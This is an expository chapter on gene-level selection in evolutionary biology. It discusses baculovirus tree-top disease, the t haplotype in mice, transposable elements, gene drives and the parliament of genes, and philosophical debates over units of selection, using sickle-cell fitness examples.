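A baculovirus, one of a family of DNA viruses that infect insects, is among the best-studied parasites of this kind. Caterpillars swallow the virus when they eat contaminated leaves. Many then become restless and climb, and they die high on the plant. Their bodies liquefy and release virus onto the leaves, where other caterpillars eat it. German foresters call this *Wipfelkrankheit*, or tree-top disease, and a report of it had appeared by 1891, according to *Baculovirus entry into the central nervous system of Spodoptera exigua caterpillars* (2024).

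The virus has a gene, *egt*, that encodes an enzyme that inactivates the caterpillar's moulting hormone. An infected caterpillar therefore does not moult. It feeds for longer, as *Viral- and fungal-mediated behavioral manipulation of hosts* explains, which gives the virus more time to multiply. Researchers suspected that *egt* was also involved in the climbing, so they infected caterpillars with either the ordinary virus or a version with the gene removed. *Host Manipulation, Gene Editing, and Non-Traditional Model Organisms* (2022) reports that the climbing almost completely disappeared without *egt*.

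This is strong evidence for the first condition, because a difference in a virus's genes produced a difference in a caterpillar's behaviour. How the gene does this is less clear. According to *BV/ODV-E26 is a conserved baculoviral inhibitory factor for optimizing viral virulence* (2024), which studied a related virus of silkworms, mutant viruses that kill quickly may do so before the host's behaviour has had time to change. Losing a gene can therefore abolish a behaviour even if the gene never acted on the nerves or muscles behind it. Even then, *egt* would count as a gene for climbing in Dawkins's sense, which requires only that it make a difference to the behaviour.

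Infected caterpillars that die high on a plant plausibly help the virus, because its particles fall on leaves where other caterpillars feed. But the viral gene *egt* also prolongs feeding, which would benefit the virus even without climbing. Selection may have favoured the gene for that reason at first, with climbing as a by-product. To show that climbing is itself an adaptation of the virus, researchers would want to compare the number of new infections from caterpillars that die high up with the number from otherwise similar ones that die low down.

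*Divergent Behavioral Phenotypes and Transcriptomic Reprogramming in Lymantria dispar Larvae* (2026) found that caterpillars of one species behaved differently depending on whether a virus, a bacterium or a fungus had infected them, which is evidence against the idea that any sick caterpillar climbs. The host also matters, since silkworms infected with their own baculovirus move about more but do not climb, according to *The PI3K/AKT Pathway and PTEN Gene Are Involved in "Tree-Top Disease"* (2022). That paper also implicates one of the caterpillar's own genes in the behaviour. The climb is therefore a joint effect of the virus's genes and the caterpillar's, and only the virus's genes gain from it.

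Tree-top disease also challenges the idea that an adaptation has an owner. Godfrey-Smith thinks that talk of ownership is mostly metaphor. In his view, there are facts about which things have an adapted structure as a part and which things it has helped in their dealings with the world, but no further fact about whose it is. A deer's legs are part of the deer and have helped the deer, but the muscles an infected caterpillar climbs with are part of an animal that dies as a result, and any help goes to the virus.

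### Why genes come in bodies at all

If the effects of genes can spread so widely, it is puzzling that life consists mostly of separate organisms. Genes could in principle have remained loose in the sea, or built sprawling masses of tissue with no clear beginning or end. Dawkins addressed this puzzle in the last chapter of *The Extended Phenotype*, "Rediscovering the Organism". John Endler, who reviewed the book in 1983, found no satisfactory answer there. Dawkins set out his answer again in a chapter he added to *The Selfish Gene* in 1989.

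Dawkins asked readers to imagine two seaweeds. Splurge-weed reproduces when pieces of it break off and grow, while bottle-wrack releases single cells, each of which grows into a new plant. Bottle-wrack's life cycle therefore passes through a bottleneck one cell wide in every generation. Dawkins thought this allowed selection to make much larger changes to the body. A piece of splurge-weed already has its tissues in place and can only modify them, but a bottle-wrack begins again from one cell, so a mutation that acts early in its growth can change the whole plan of the body. A regular cycle also lets genes act at particular stages of growth.

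The bottleneck also affects the cells themselves. Suppose a tenth of the cells in a growing seaweed carry a new mutation. If the plant reproduces through single cells, about one offspring in ten will carry the mutation in every cell and the rest will lack it. If it sheds random clumps of 100 cells, nearly all its offspring will be mixtures, most with 4 to 16 per cent mutant cells. Real clumps consist of neighbouring cells, which are often close relatives, so the contrast would be less sharp. But single-cell reproduction still makes plants differ more from one another and makes the cells within each plant more alike. Selection can then act on differences between whole plants, and a plant's cells have little to gain by competing with each other.

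Dawkins's other explanation for why organisms exist is that the genes in an animal's body normally leave it by the same route. They reach the next generation only through its sperm or eggs, so whatever helps the animal breed tends to help them all. The caterpillar's genes need it to become a moth and mate, while the virus's genes leave through its liquefied body. When a parasite's genes leave through the host's eggs, much more of what helps the host's genes also helps the parasite's. Dawkins's example was a beetle with bacteria that live in its eggs, and he expected parasites of this kind to become less harmful and perhaps eventually merge with their hosts. On this view, genes belong to the same body if they leave it by the same route, and the skin is only a rough guide to which genes those are.

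The boundary of the organism is not basic, because selection can build a stone case or a change in another animal's behaviour by the same process that builds a leg, and evolutionary theory must also explain why bodies exist. But this does not mean biologists can leave organisms out of their explanations. Dawkins's own account of the bottleneck depends on them, since he argues that selection among whole bodies works better when each body starts from one cell. Eva Jablonka's *From replicators to heritably varying phenotypic traits* (2004) gives the organism a more active role in evolution than Dawkins did, though it credits his book with provoking the approach.

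Clarke (2010) also rejects the suggestion that the individual is dispensable, and argues that biologists urgently need to settle what counts as one. Anyone who measures fitness by counting offspring has to know where one individual stops and the next begins. When a strawberry plant sends out a runner that takes root, it has either had an offspring or grown larger, and its fitness depends on which.

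## Genes that spread at the organism's expense

The genes in a deer can gain by cooperating because they all leave its body in its eggs or sperm. But each egg carries only one allele of each pair, so an allele's success also depends on how meiosis divides the pair among the eggs. Biologists call meiosis fair when each allele gets an equal share. Meiosis is fair in a doe with one F allele and one S allele, so F cannot gain at S's expense inside her. It spreads only if it helps its carriers or their relatives to leave more young.

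Much of evolutionary theory assumes fair meiosis. Allen and McAvoy (2018), in *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure*, built a very general model of selection between two alleles, starting from the places on chromosomes that hold them. They had to add assumptions, including fair meiosis, to restate their results in terms of individuals. Without fair meiosis, knowing how many offspring each individual leaves may not be enough to predict which allele will spread.

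Some genes get more than their share of transmission. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines selfish elements as stretches of DNA that can enhance their own transmission even if this does nothing for the organism or harms it. This sense of "selfish" is narrower than Dawkins's, which covers every allele that selection favours, including F.

### The t haplotype in mice

The best-known example is the t haplotype of house mice, which geneticists have studied since 1927. A haplotype is a set of neighbouring alleles that are inherited together. A male with one t chromosome and one ordinary chromosome (+) makes equal numbers of t and + sperm. But t produces both a poison that stops the + sperm from swimming properly and an antidote that protects the t sperm. According to Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011), in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, such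 males in the wild typically pass t to about 90 per cent of their offspring. Biologists call this meiotic drive, although the poison acts after meiosis.

*Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* measured the effect in laboratory crosses. When only the father carried t, 89.7 per cent of 175 young inherited it. When only the mother did, 51.8 per cent of 203 young inherited it, which is not significantly different from half. When both parents carried t, 78.6 per cent of the surviving young had it, less than the 90.7 per cent expected from the other crosses. Something about carrier mothers seems to reduce the advantage of t sperm.

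Most versions of t kill mouse embryos that inherit two copies. With other versions, some t/t mice survive, but the males are sterile. Males that inherit two different lethal versions are also sterile. If two carriers mate and 90 per cent of the father's working sperm carry t, about 45 per cent of their embryos get two copies.

The haplotype covers a third of a chromosome, or 30 to 40 million bases. At the human rate of recombination, a stretch that long would last only about three generations on average. But t contains four inversions, segments that run backwards compared with the ordinary chromosome, and these block recombination with it. By Dawkins's test, the whole block is a single gene. If recombination separated the poison from the antidote, the poison could disable the sperm that carried it. But as *Ancient gene drives* explains, drivers that seldom recombine tend to build up harmful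 mutations, which may be how t became lethal.

### How common t should be

Suppose that mice mate at random in a very large population, that a share H of the adults of each sex carries t, and that t makes up a share m of a carrier male's working sperm. Then t is in mH of the sperm that fertilise eggs and in H/2 of the eggs. A share mH²/2 of embryos gets two copies and dies. The frequency of t stops changing when carriers make up the same share of the survivors as they did of the parents:

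H = (mH + H/2 − mH²) / (1 − mH²/2).

Solving this gives H = 1 − √((1 − m)/m). Each carrier has one copy of t and one of +, so the frequency of t is half of H:

q = 1/2 − √(m(1 − m))/(2m).

| Share of t in a carrier male's working sperm (m) | Frequency of t (q) | Adults that carry t | Embryos that die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.385 | 77% | 28% |

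Selection would remove t if meiosis were fair. With m at 0.9, the number of carriers grows by 40 per cent per generation while t is rare, and levels off only when a fifth of all embryos die from inheriting two copies.

Far fewer than two thirds of wild mice carry t. Manser and colleagues give t a frequency of 0.05 to 0.15, which means about 10 to 30 per cent of mice are carriers. Bennett's older paper, *Population Genetics of T/t Complex Mutations*, put carriers at 35 per cent in populations known to have t, and at about 25 per cent after including most of the populations where small samples had turned up none.

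### Small groups and multiple mates

Lewontin and Dunn (1960), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of a Polymorphism in the House Mouse*, looked for the explanation in the small groups in which mice breed. A group usually has about 8 to 12 members, and a dominant male keeps outsiders away. In their computer simulations, as Bennett describes them, populations of ten males and ten females behaved much like an infinite population, with t at about 40 per cent. But populations of about eight mice were almost certain to lose t eventually, because the last copies can easily disappear by chance in so small a group. A single carrier male could then bring it back. On this account, t is rare overall because many groups have lost it and no new carrier has yet arrived.

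Bennett and others tested this on Great Gull Island, off New York, where the mice had no t. In 1956 and 1957 they released carrier males near the centre of the island. By the 1960s t had spread across almost the whole island, but none of the 39 mice sampled between 1969 and 1972 carried it. The result fits the simulations, although a single island cannot show that chance caused the loss. The experiment ended in 1974, when pet-shop mice escaped into the population.

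Chance loss of this kind is not selection between groups, but t can also cause such selection when it sterilises males instead of killing embryos. If all the males in a small group are t/t, the group has no young and dies out, along with its copies of t. Lewontin argued in 1970 that t was therefore under selection at three levels at once, favoured among the sperm of carrier males but selected against among mice and among groups. He counted it as one of only two well-documented cases of selection between populations. Lloyd says the early mouse work suggested the kind of higher-level interactor that biologists investigated in the 1980s.

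Most versions of t found in the wild are lethal, though, and extinction cannot explain why these are rare. Their t/t embryos die before birth, so no group can be made up of t/t males. Lewontin and Dunn's appeal to chance is also doubtful. A later computer study, *Impact of migration and fitness on the stability of lethal t-haplotype polymorphism*, found that some group sizes and migration rates gave the natural frequencies, but the range was too narrow to be biologically plausible. Weaker drive or much less healthy carriers would also have given those frequencies. The study suggested that there may be no stable low frequency, and that some populations have lost t, others have a great deal of it, and the rest are moving between these states.

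Manser and colleagues followed one population in a barn near Zurich that mice could enter and leave freely, testing 2,177 pups over five and a half years. The frequency of t fell from 0.24 among the first adults to about 0.045, although male carriers passed it to 90 per cent of their young and female carriers lived longer than other females. The mice moved around the barn too much for isolated groups to explain the fall, and inbreeding did not explain it either.

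Their explanation is that females mate with more than one male. A carrier male has disabled most of his + sperm, so he has only about 56 per cent as many working sperm as a normal male. When the sperm of two males compete, his tend to lose. Even if every female mated twice, this shortage alone would cut the proportion of carriers by only about a fifth, which is not enough. His remaining sperm must also be worse competitors, and there is some evidence that they are. In four litters with both kinds of father, carriers sired 19 per cent of the young.

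Simulations matched the decline in the barn well when 60 or 95 per cent of females mated twice. Paternity tests found several fathers in only about 30 per cent of litters, but they would miss any double mating in which one male fathered all the pups. *Selfish migrants*, a later simulation study, also assumed that nearly half of females had several mates, and it produced an average carrier frequency of 32 per cent, at the top of the natural range. Multiple mating seems the most promising explanation so far, but it depends heavily on t sperm being weak competitors, and four litters are thin evidence for that.

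### Transposable elements and "selfish DNA"

Transposable elements can also spread without disabling any sperm or biasing meiosis. They are stretches of DNA that move from one place in the genome to another, and many leave a copy behind. If a deer has an element on one chromosome, half of her fawns inherit it. If the element copies itself to a second, unrelated chromosome, three quarters of them inherit at least one copy. With copies on three such chromosomes, seven eighths do.

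In 1980, *Nature* published two papers on such DNA side by side, one by Leslie Orgel and Francis Crick and the other by Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza. Both addressed the old puzzle of why the amount of DNA in a species has so little to do with how complex the organism seems. Most biologists had looked for some use the extra DNA might have for the organism. Both pairs argued instead that DNA with a transmission advantage can spread whether or not it is useful to the organism. Dawkins had suggested something similar in *The Selfish Gene*, where he compared surplus DNA to a parasite or a harmless passenger.

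By the usual estimates, transposable elements and their remains make up nearly half of the human genome. The share of the genome in conflict with the rest is smaller, because most of the human copies can no longer move, and an inactive copy may take millions of years to mutate beyond recognition. Some insertions have also turned out to be useful, including in fruit flies.

Active elements can do serious damage. An element called P spread through wild populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* during the twentieth century, while laboratory stocks collected earlier remained free of it. According to *Levels of P-element-induced hybrid dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans*, crosses between males with P and females without it can produce offspring with small gonads, broken and rearranged chromosomes, or complete sterility. Wild flies suffer much less because hosts evolve ways to silence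 such elements, often with small RNA molecules that recognise them.

### Synthetic gene drives

Geneticists can now build such elements. The most common design uses the gene-editing system CRISPR to cut the partner chromosome at the place where the drive would sit. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the chromosome that has the drive, so an animal that inherited one copy ends up with two in its egg-forming or sperm-forming cells. Nearly all of its young then inherit the drive.

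If the copying never failed and the drive did its carriers no harm, a drive that started on 1 per cent of chromosomes would be on more than 99 per cent after nine generations. Allele F, with a 10 per cent advantage in the simple model of the herd, would need about 97. A drive can therefore spread even if it does considerable harm, which makes it attractive for controlling pests. In 2018 Andrea Crisanti's group at Imperial College London reported that a drive that sterilises female malaria mosquitoes had spread through caged populations within 7 to 11 generations and made them collapse.

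Wild populations are larger and more varied, and a mutation at the cutting site can make a chromosome immune. Even so, Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026) write in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements* that researchers are developing synthetic elements to suppress or alter pest species.

### The parliament of genes

Some genes can spread while harming their carriers, yet organisms still work well. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh suggested that this is because the rest of the genome usually suppresses such genes. A driving gene benefits from its drive, as do the genes close beside it on the chromosome. Genes elsewhere in the genome don't benefit, but they too are passed on less when the animal has fewer young. A mutation in any of these genes can therefore spread if it suppresses the drive, and they greatly outnumber the genes that benefit. Leigh compared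 the genome to a parliament, in which this majority, the "commonwealth", usually prevails over the "cabal" of the driving gene and its neighbours.

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned this into a model. They considered elements that gain by distorting some trait of the organism, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. Suppose that one copy of an element reaches a share (1 + b)/2 of a carrier's young, where b is zero under fair meiosis, and reduces the number of young by a proportion c. The element spreads if

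c < b(1 − c).

An element that reaches 90 per cent of the young has b = 0.8, so it can spread even if its carriers have 44 per cent fewer offspring. But a gene that suppresses it also spreads if suppression reduces the organism's offspring by less than c. Suppression probably reduces them only slightly. In one known case, a gene in flies destroys the RNA messages of an element that distorts the sex ratio.

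An element can therefore escape suppression only if its effects are mild. Scott and West also found that selection tends to make mild elements stronger, because stronger distortion often increases their transmission. This continues until selection favours suppressing them.

New elements keep arising, and each does some damage before a suppressor appears. In the model, if elements and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, and a fraction θ of genes would gain from a given distortion, traits are distorted on average by θ/(1 − θ) of the full amount. Scott and West estimate θ at about 0.04 for genes in women that would benefit from an excess of daughters, which gives an average distortion of about 4 per cent. This result helps explain why biologists can usually treat an animal as having what philosophers call unity of purpose, with all its traits serving one goal.

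Scott and West's parliament of genes argument does not explain the mice, however, because it sets aside drivers that gain simply by disabling rival sperm. Such a driver gains nothing from making the animal worse at anything else. Its harm is a side effect that every gene in the animal, including the driver, would do better without. But the harm can still be severe, and suppressors of t seem to be rare in wild mice, although laboratories have reported some. Manser and colleagues suggest that genes which make females mate with several males could also count as suppressors. If they are right, other genes in the mice do counter t, but through behaviour instead of inside the cell.

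Other drivers escape notice because they have spread to every copy of their chromosome in the population. With no competing version left to exclude, their drive has no further effect. Drivers that do the organism little or no harm should reach this point quickly, so the drivers that biologists detect tend to be harmful. Nobody yet knows how common drive is in people, and *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* describes research on humans and livestock as still in its infancy.

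### What the cases prove

The success of t shows that selection does not always favour what is good for the organism. It also answers Gould's objection that selection cannot act directly on genes, at least for this gene. Within a single male, the poison harms sperm that lack t and spares sperm that have it, so t can gain without the male living longer or mating more often.

When a gene and its carrier both benefit, as F and the deer do, we cannot tell from the outcome which of them the trait is for. To supporters of the gene's-eye view, a gene that spreads despite harming its carrier suggests that selection was favouring genes all along, and that organisms usually benefit only because their genes have no better way to get copied.

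This goes too far. The t gene is an interactor in the testes of a carrier male, but F is not an interactor in deer, because the wolves chase whole deer and F does not interact with S inside them. The fact that some genes are interactors doesn't show that all of them are, just as a bee colony's adaptations don't show that every herd has group adaptations. Lewontin could use the same mouse gene as evidence that selection works at several levels, of which sperm are only one.

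A supporter can reply that the genes opposing t also spread by leaving more copies. Counting copies therefore covers t, its suppressors and F in the same way, while counting offspring does not. This advantage is why geneticists studying drive count alleles. But it shows only that alleles are the replicators in all these cases, which few people in the debate deny.

The cases bear more directly on what owns an adaptation. The poison and antidote fit together closely and make sense only as a device for spreading t, so this adaptation does seem to belong to a gene rather than to the mouse. The deer's legs, by contrast, keep the deer alive, which helps every gene in it that has a fair chance of reaching its fawns, including genes that had no part in building the legs. To show that the legs are nevertheless for the good of genes, Dawkins still needs his premise that adaptations are for the good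 of whatever lasts, and the t case doesn't support that premise.

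## Do genes cause selection or only record it?

The t haplotype gains copies by disabling rival sperm, so it clearly helps cause its own spread. Most alleles gain or lose copies only through what happens to whole animals. When wolves catch the slower deer, allele F becomes more common, but perhaps its frequency only records which deer survived, as a shop's accounts record its sales without causing them. The philosopher William Wimsatt raised this worry, now known as the bookkeeping objection, in 1980.

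*Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (Sober and Lewontin, 1982) developed the objection that genes may only record selection, in reply to an argument from simplicity. Biologists can represent any evolution by natural selection by giving each allele a fitness, and some had concluded that it is simpler to regard all selection as selection for or against single genes. Sober and Lewontin argued that such a description can always be available even when it doesn't identify the cause of selection.

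Sober later illustrated the point with a toy that sorts balls by size. Only the smallest balls fit through its holes, and these happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. An allele differs somewhat from the colour of a ball, however, because F helps to make a deer's legs long, whereas being green does not make a ball small. Deciding whether genes are causes or mere correlates therefore requires looking at what they do.

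### Selection that leaves the alleles level

The usual test case is a human gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Its common allele is A. Another allele, S (unrelated to the deer's S), causes sickle-cell disease in people who inherit two copies. A single copy seldom does much harm and protects against severe malaria. Suppose that in a region where malaria is common, 90 per cent of AA children, all AS children and 20 per cent of SS children survive to become parents. These figures are illustrative and assume that survivors of every genotype have the same number of children.

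If people choose partners without regard to this gene, a child's two alleles are independent draws from the population. Let q be the frequency of S. A copy of A then has another A as its partner with probability 1 − q, and an S with probability q. The average fitnesses of the two alleles are

w_A = 0.9(1 − q) + 1.0q

w_S = 1.0(1 − q) + 0.2q.

They are equal, at about 0.911, when q is 1/9 (about 0.111). In 8,100 births at that frequency, the genotypes fare as follows.

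| Genotype | Born | Survive | Die |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 6,400 | 5,760 | 640 |
| AS | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| SS | 100 | 20 | 80 |

These children are born with 14,400 copies of A and 1,800 of S. The survivors have 13,120 and 1,640. Each allele has lost 8.9 per cent of its copies, so S still makes up one ninth of the total. Selection among the children is severe, since an SS child has only a fifth of an AS child's chance of surviving, but the two alleles have the same average fitness. Anyone who saw only those averages would think no selection was taking place.

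The averages also depend on how common S is. At a frequency of 5 per cent, S has a fitness of 0.96 and A has 0.905, so S spreads. At 20 per cent, S has 0.84 and A has 0.92, so S declines. A copy of S has the same effect on a child with a given partner allele in both populations, and only the mix of partner alleles differs. Sober and Lewontin's side thinks this suggests that selection acts on genotypes and that an allele's fitness is calculated afterwards.

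### The partner allele as environment

Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher defended the gene in "The Return of the Gene" (1988), and Kenneth Waters developed a similar defence in 1991. Dawkins had already treated the other genes in a body as part of an allele's surroundings. Sterelny and Kitcher treated the other allele at the same locus in the same way. Lloyd (2005) explains in *Why the Gene Will Not Return* that they divided all copies of the gene into those paired with an A and those paired with an S.

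| Partner | Fitness of a copy of A | Fitness of a copy of S |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| S | 1.0 | 0.2 |

In each row, one allele consistently does better. S has an advantage of 0.1 beside A and a disadvantage of 0.8 beside S. When q is 1/9, eight ninths of copies are beside A and one ninth are beside S, so the advantage adds 0.089 to the difference in average fitness and the disadvantage subtracts 0.089. On this account, selection on the alleles continues at the balance point, but in opposite directions in the two environments. If F did better than S in one valley and worse in the next, we would likewise say that selection was acting in both, even if the totals were equal.

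In *The empirical nonequivalence of genic and genotypic models of selection*, Brandon and Nijhout (2006) argued that gene-level and genotype-level models make different predictions in cases like this, where selection maintains a stable balance. They thought that selection vanished at the balance point in the gene-level models, which would matter once chance shifted the allele frequencies. Suppose that S falls to 5 per cent by chance. The genotype model predicts that it will rise, on average, to about 5.3 per cent in the next generation. A model that gave both alleles a permanent fitness of 0.911 would predict no change.

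*Is There an Empirical Disagreement between Genic and Genotypic Selection Models?* (2011) replies that Brandon and Nijhout failed to show that the models make incompatible predictions. That seems right for the model Sterelny and Kitcher intended. When S becomes rarer, a larger share of its copies are paired with A, and the second table then gives S a higher average fitness than A, so the prediction is the same 5.3 per cent. Someone would get the prediction wrong only by keeping the averages and discarding the table.

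### What the pluralists claim

Sterelny, Kitcher and Waters call their view pluralism. They hold that accounts of the same selection process at different levels can be equally correct, and that one of the best accounts will always be at the level of the gene. In their 1990 paper, they wrote that once biologists and philosophers recognised this, they could give up "quibbling about the real unit of selection".

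This is weaker than the position of *The Selfish Gene*, which treated the gene's point of view as the right one. Dawkins had moved towards pluralism by *The Extended Phenotype*, where he compared the gene's and the organism's points of view to the two ways of seeing a Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. But if both views are equally good, being able to take the gene's view doesn't show that adaptations are for the good of genes, since the same reasoning could be used to conclude that they are for the good of organisms.

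The pluralists did not treat the levels quite equally. They guaranteed that a gene-level account would be available but gave no such guarantee for other levels, so Lloyd regards Sterelny and Kitcher's position as a form of reductionism. Sterelny and Kitcher also accused their opponents of believing in "targets of selection" that do not exist. This is hard to reconcile with pluralism, because if a model in which selection acts on genotypes is as good as one in which it acts on alleles, genotypes can be called targets as legitimately as alleles can.

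### Borrowed facts

Lloyd mainly objects that the gene-level model depends on the genotype model it is meant to replace. The entries in the second table are the survival rates of the three genotypes, arranged by allele. The 2011 reply to Brandon and Nijhout traces a similar objection to Sober and Lewontin, who held that the gene-level model follows from the genotype model and leaves out information about causes. Lloyd points out that even the model Godfrey-Smith and Lewontin built from allele frequencies in 1993 had a genotype's fitness as a parameter.

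Waters accepts that the numbers are the same but thinks they have different meanings. In a genotype model, 1.0 is the fitness of the pair AS, while in his model it is the fitness of a copy of S in an environment that contains A. Lloyd thinks this only renames part of the original model. She argues that scientists normally adopt new variables and revise their account of the causes because they have found new differences to explain, and that the pluralists change the variables without adding any such findings.

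Lloyd develops the point with the t haplotype in mice. To assign a fitness to the ordinary allele, +, Waters first asks whether it is paired with t. If it is, he must also ask whether the mouse is male, because t disables + sperm, which only males produce. He must then consider the mouse's breeding group, since a female cannot pass on her genes in a group where every male is sterile. Each of these environments corresponds to something that other biologists would call an interactor. She asks how Waters knows to include the group.

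He cannot find out from the gene-level description alone. Biologists had to study groups of mice to learn whether group extinction could help keep t rare, and they still disagree. Calling the group part of the allele's environment would not settle the matter. Waters suggested identifying the relevant environments using Lloyd's own test for interactors, while Sterelny and Kitcher suggested using a test Brandon had proposed. The pluralists were therefore taking part in the argument about interactors, which they had told others to give up.

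This is a good objection to the claim that pluralism dissolves the problem. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the gene-level account is true, because people can learn a fact by studying genotypes and then state it correctly in terms of alleles. Lloyd concludes that the two accounts contain the same causes under different names, which is close to what Waters had already said.

She also notes that Williams later gave interactors a large role in selection. In 1992 he wrote that selection must always act on physical entities, which might be anything from molecules to ecosystems. He still used "unit of selection" for replicators because they are what lasts.

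### Frequencies are not enough

Another objection is that allele frequencies alone are not always enough for a gene-level model to predict the next generation. They were enough in the sickle-cell example only because people chose partners at random. If S still had a frequency of 1/9 and each genotype survived at the same rate as before, but every child had two matching alleles, as could happen after prolonged close inbreeding, there would be no AS children. A would then have a fitness of 0.9 and S only 0.2, and the frequency of S would fall from 11.1 per cent to 2.7 per cent in one generation.

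Lloyd, Lewontin and Feldman (2008), in *The Generational Cycle of State Spaces and Adequate Genetical Representation*, found this kind of hidden assumption in most models of sexual populations. Alleles pair up at fertilisation and separate at meiosis, so a model must move from alleles to genotypes and back in every generation. Random mating makes the first step easy to overlook, because allele frequencies then determine genotype frequencies.

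A gene-level model can avoid this difficulty by recording more than allele frequencies, as Allen and McAvoy's does. Their model tracks which allele is at each site in each individual. A rule gives the probability that copies from some sites will replace those in others, and this probability may depend on the whole arrangement of alleles. The rule can therefore distinguish an AS child from a child with two matching alleles. For some purposes, they write, one can even ignore which sites belong to the same individual and treat the copies as if they reproduced asexually.

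This partly supports both sides. Allen and McAvoy's model follows only allele copies, as the pluralists would hope. But its rule has to reflect mating, births, deaths and the way animals interact, and somebody has to study the animals to work out the rule.

### Translating between descriptions

Ben Kerr and Godfrey-Smith worked out in 2002 how to translate one kind of description into the other. Their models were of organisms in groups, but the same algebra works for two alleles in a body. Suppose a male mouse with one t and one + fathers ten young, nine of which inherit t. We can describe the alleles separately, with nine copies for t and one for +. Or we can describe the pair, with ten copies in total and a share of 0.9 for t. Each description can be calculated from the other.

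In general, if a group of n members has i of one type, and each of these leaves α copies while each of the others leaves β, the group's total output and the first type's share of it are

total = iα + (n − i)β

share = iα / total.

If both types are present, the total and share also determine α and β, so the translation loses no information. In an AS child with fair meiosis, S's share is one half whether the child is healthy or not. In the second description, all selection in the sickle-cell case therefore comes from differences between pairs rather than within them. In a male with t, there is also a difference within the pair. The first description doesn't separate these two kinds of difference.

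Kerr and Godfrey-Smith recommended switching between the two points of view, since each can reveal something that is hard to see from the other. Their result supports pluralism about descriptions that track who is grouped with whom, but not a model that keeps only overall averages. Biologists have similarly claimed that models of kin selection and group selection are equivalent, though Lloyd, Lewontin and Feldman have questioned this.

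### Whether levels are real

Realists hold that there are facts about the levels at which selection acts, regardless of what anyone chooses to study. Conventionalists think people define the levels to suit their purposes. Waters described his position as "tempered realism". He believes selection has real causes, but that there can be more than one correct way to divide them into levels.

A recent form of realism counts a level as genuine only if the entities at that level are functional units, meaning that each part's contribution depends on the others. The sickle-cell genotypes seem to qualify. If each copy of S changed survival by a fixed amount, AS children would have a fitness of 0.55, halfway between 0.9 for AA and 0.2 for SS. Their fitness in the example is 1.0. In the deer herd, by contrast, 80 per cent of FF animals survived the winter, 70 per cent of FS and 60 per cent of SS, so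 each F added ten percentage points whatever its partner was.

A conventionalist could object that whether effects add up depends on how we measure them. In the herd, replacing the first F with S lowers survival from 80 to 70 per cent, and replacing the second lowers it from 70 to 60. Each replacement lowers survival by ten percentage points, but the proportional losses are 12.5 and 14.3 per cent. The alleles therefore contribute independently if we count percentage points but not if we count proportions, even though the biological facts about the deer are the same.

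This objection does not work for the sickle-cell case. AS has the highest fitness, so no scale that preserves the order of the genotypes can place it between the other two. S helps beside A and harms beside another S however one measures survival, which gives the realist at least one fact that does not depend on a choice of scale. But this fact is about how alleles combine, and the pluralist's table contains it too. It also does not identify every interactor in Hull's sense, because wolves catch whole deer even when the effects of the alleles are additive.

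### What a cause has to do

Sober had another reason for denying that S is a cause here. He thought a cause of survival in a population must raise the chance of survival in at least some circumstances and lower it in none. By this standard F is a cause, because it helps a deer whichever allele is beside it, but S is not. On Sober's account, the bookkeeping objection therefore applies to some genes but not others.

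Requiring a cause of selection to help throughout the population seems too strict. Dark moths survive better than pale ones in sooty woods and worse in clean ones. If a population is spread across both, dark colour does not help throughout it, but we still say that selection favours dark colour in the sooty woods. Sterelny and Kitcher argue that we should treat the sickle-cell allele S the same way in bodies that also contain the normal allele A. Sober can reply that a wood is outside the moth, whereas the partner allele is inside the body that survives malaria or dies of it. That is a reason to call the body the interactor, but it does not show that S has no effect.

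In 1982, Brandon proposed a test for finding the entity whose traits make the difference most directly. If two deer run equally fast and are alike in every other way that matters to wolves, their chances of survival are the same even if one is FF and the other SS. But if two FF deer differ in speed because one has an injured leg, their chances differ. In Brandon's terms, the phenotype "screens off" the genotype. His test is a good way to find what the wolves act on, and it supports Gould's view that selection acts directly on organisms. But it does not rule out genes as causes, just as pulling a trigger is still a cause of what the bullet hits even though the bullet's path screens off the trigger's movement.

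Some of these disputes are about facts. Biologists can observe survival rates, mating patterns and the effects of belonging to a group, and they can calculate whether two models make the same predictions. Sober, Brandon and the pluralists could agree about all of this in the sickle-cell case and still disagree about whether S is a cause, because they have different criteria for causes. Sober requires an effect that never reverses, Brandon looks for the most direct influence, and Sterelny and Kitcher require only a steady effect in a specified environment.

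Another, more ordinary test is to ask what would happen if someone changed the gene. Replacing S with A in an AS embryo would reduce the child's chance of survival from 100 to 90 per cent. Replacing one S with A in an SS embryo would raise it from 20 to 100. Everyone in the debate would predict these results, and they make S a cause of survival and death in the sense that matters to a doctor. The average fitness of 0.911 is not a cause in this sense, because it only summarises how copies of the allele fared in different children. The bookkeeping objection is therefore correct about that average, but it does not apply to the allele.

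## How gene selection explains help for relatives

Most of the females in an ant colony are workers that never breed and spend their lives raising the queen's young. Selection favours traits that leave more offspring, so it is hard to see how selection could favour workers that leave none. Darwin thought ants posed the most important challenge to his theory. As Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson recount in *The evolution of eusociality* (2010), he compared the workers to a well-flavoured vegetable and the queen to the plant that produced it, and reasoned that selection acted on the colony as a whole.

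R. A. Fisher met a similar puzzle in caterpillars that taste bad to birds. A bird that tries one learns to leave the rest alone, but the caterpillar it tried usually dies. Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, quotes Fisher's answer that the survivors nearby are probably the victim's brothers and sisters. Fisher reckoned that protecting a sibling counts only half as much as protecting oneself, but a brood may contain many siblings.

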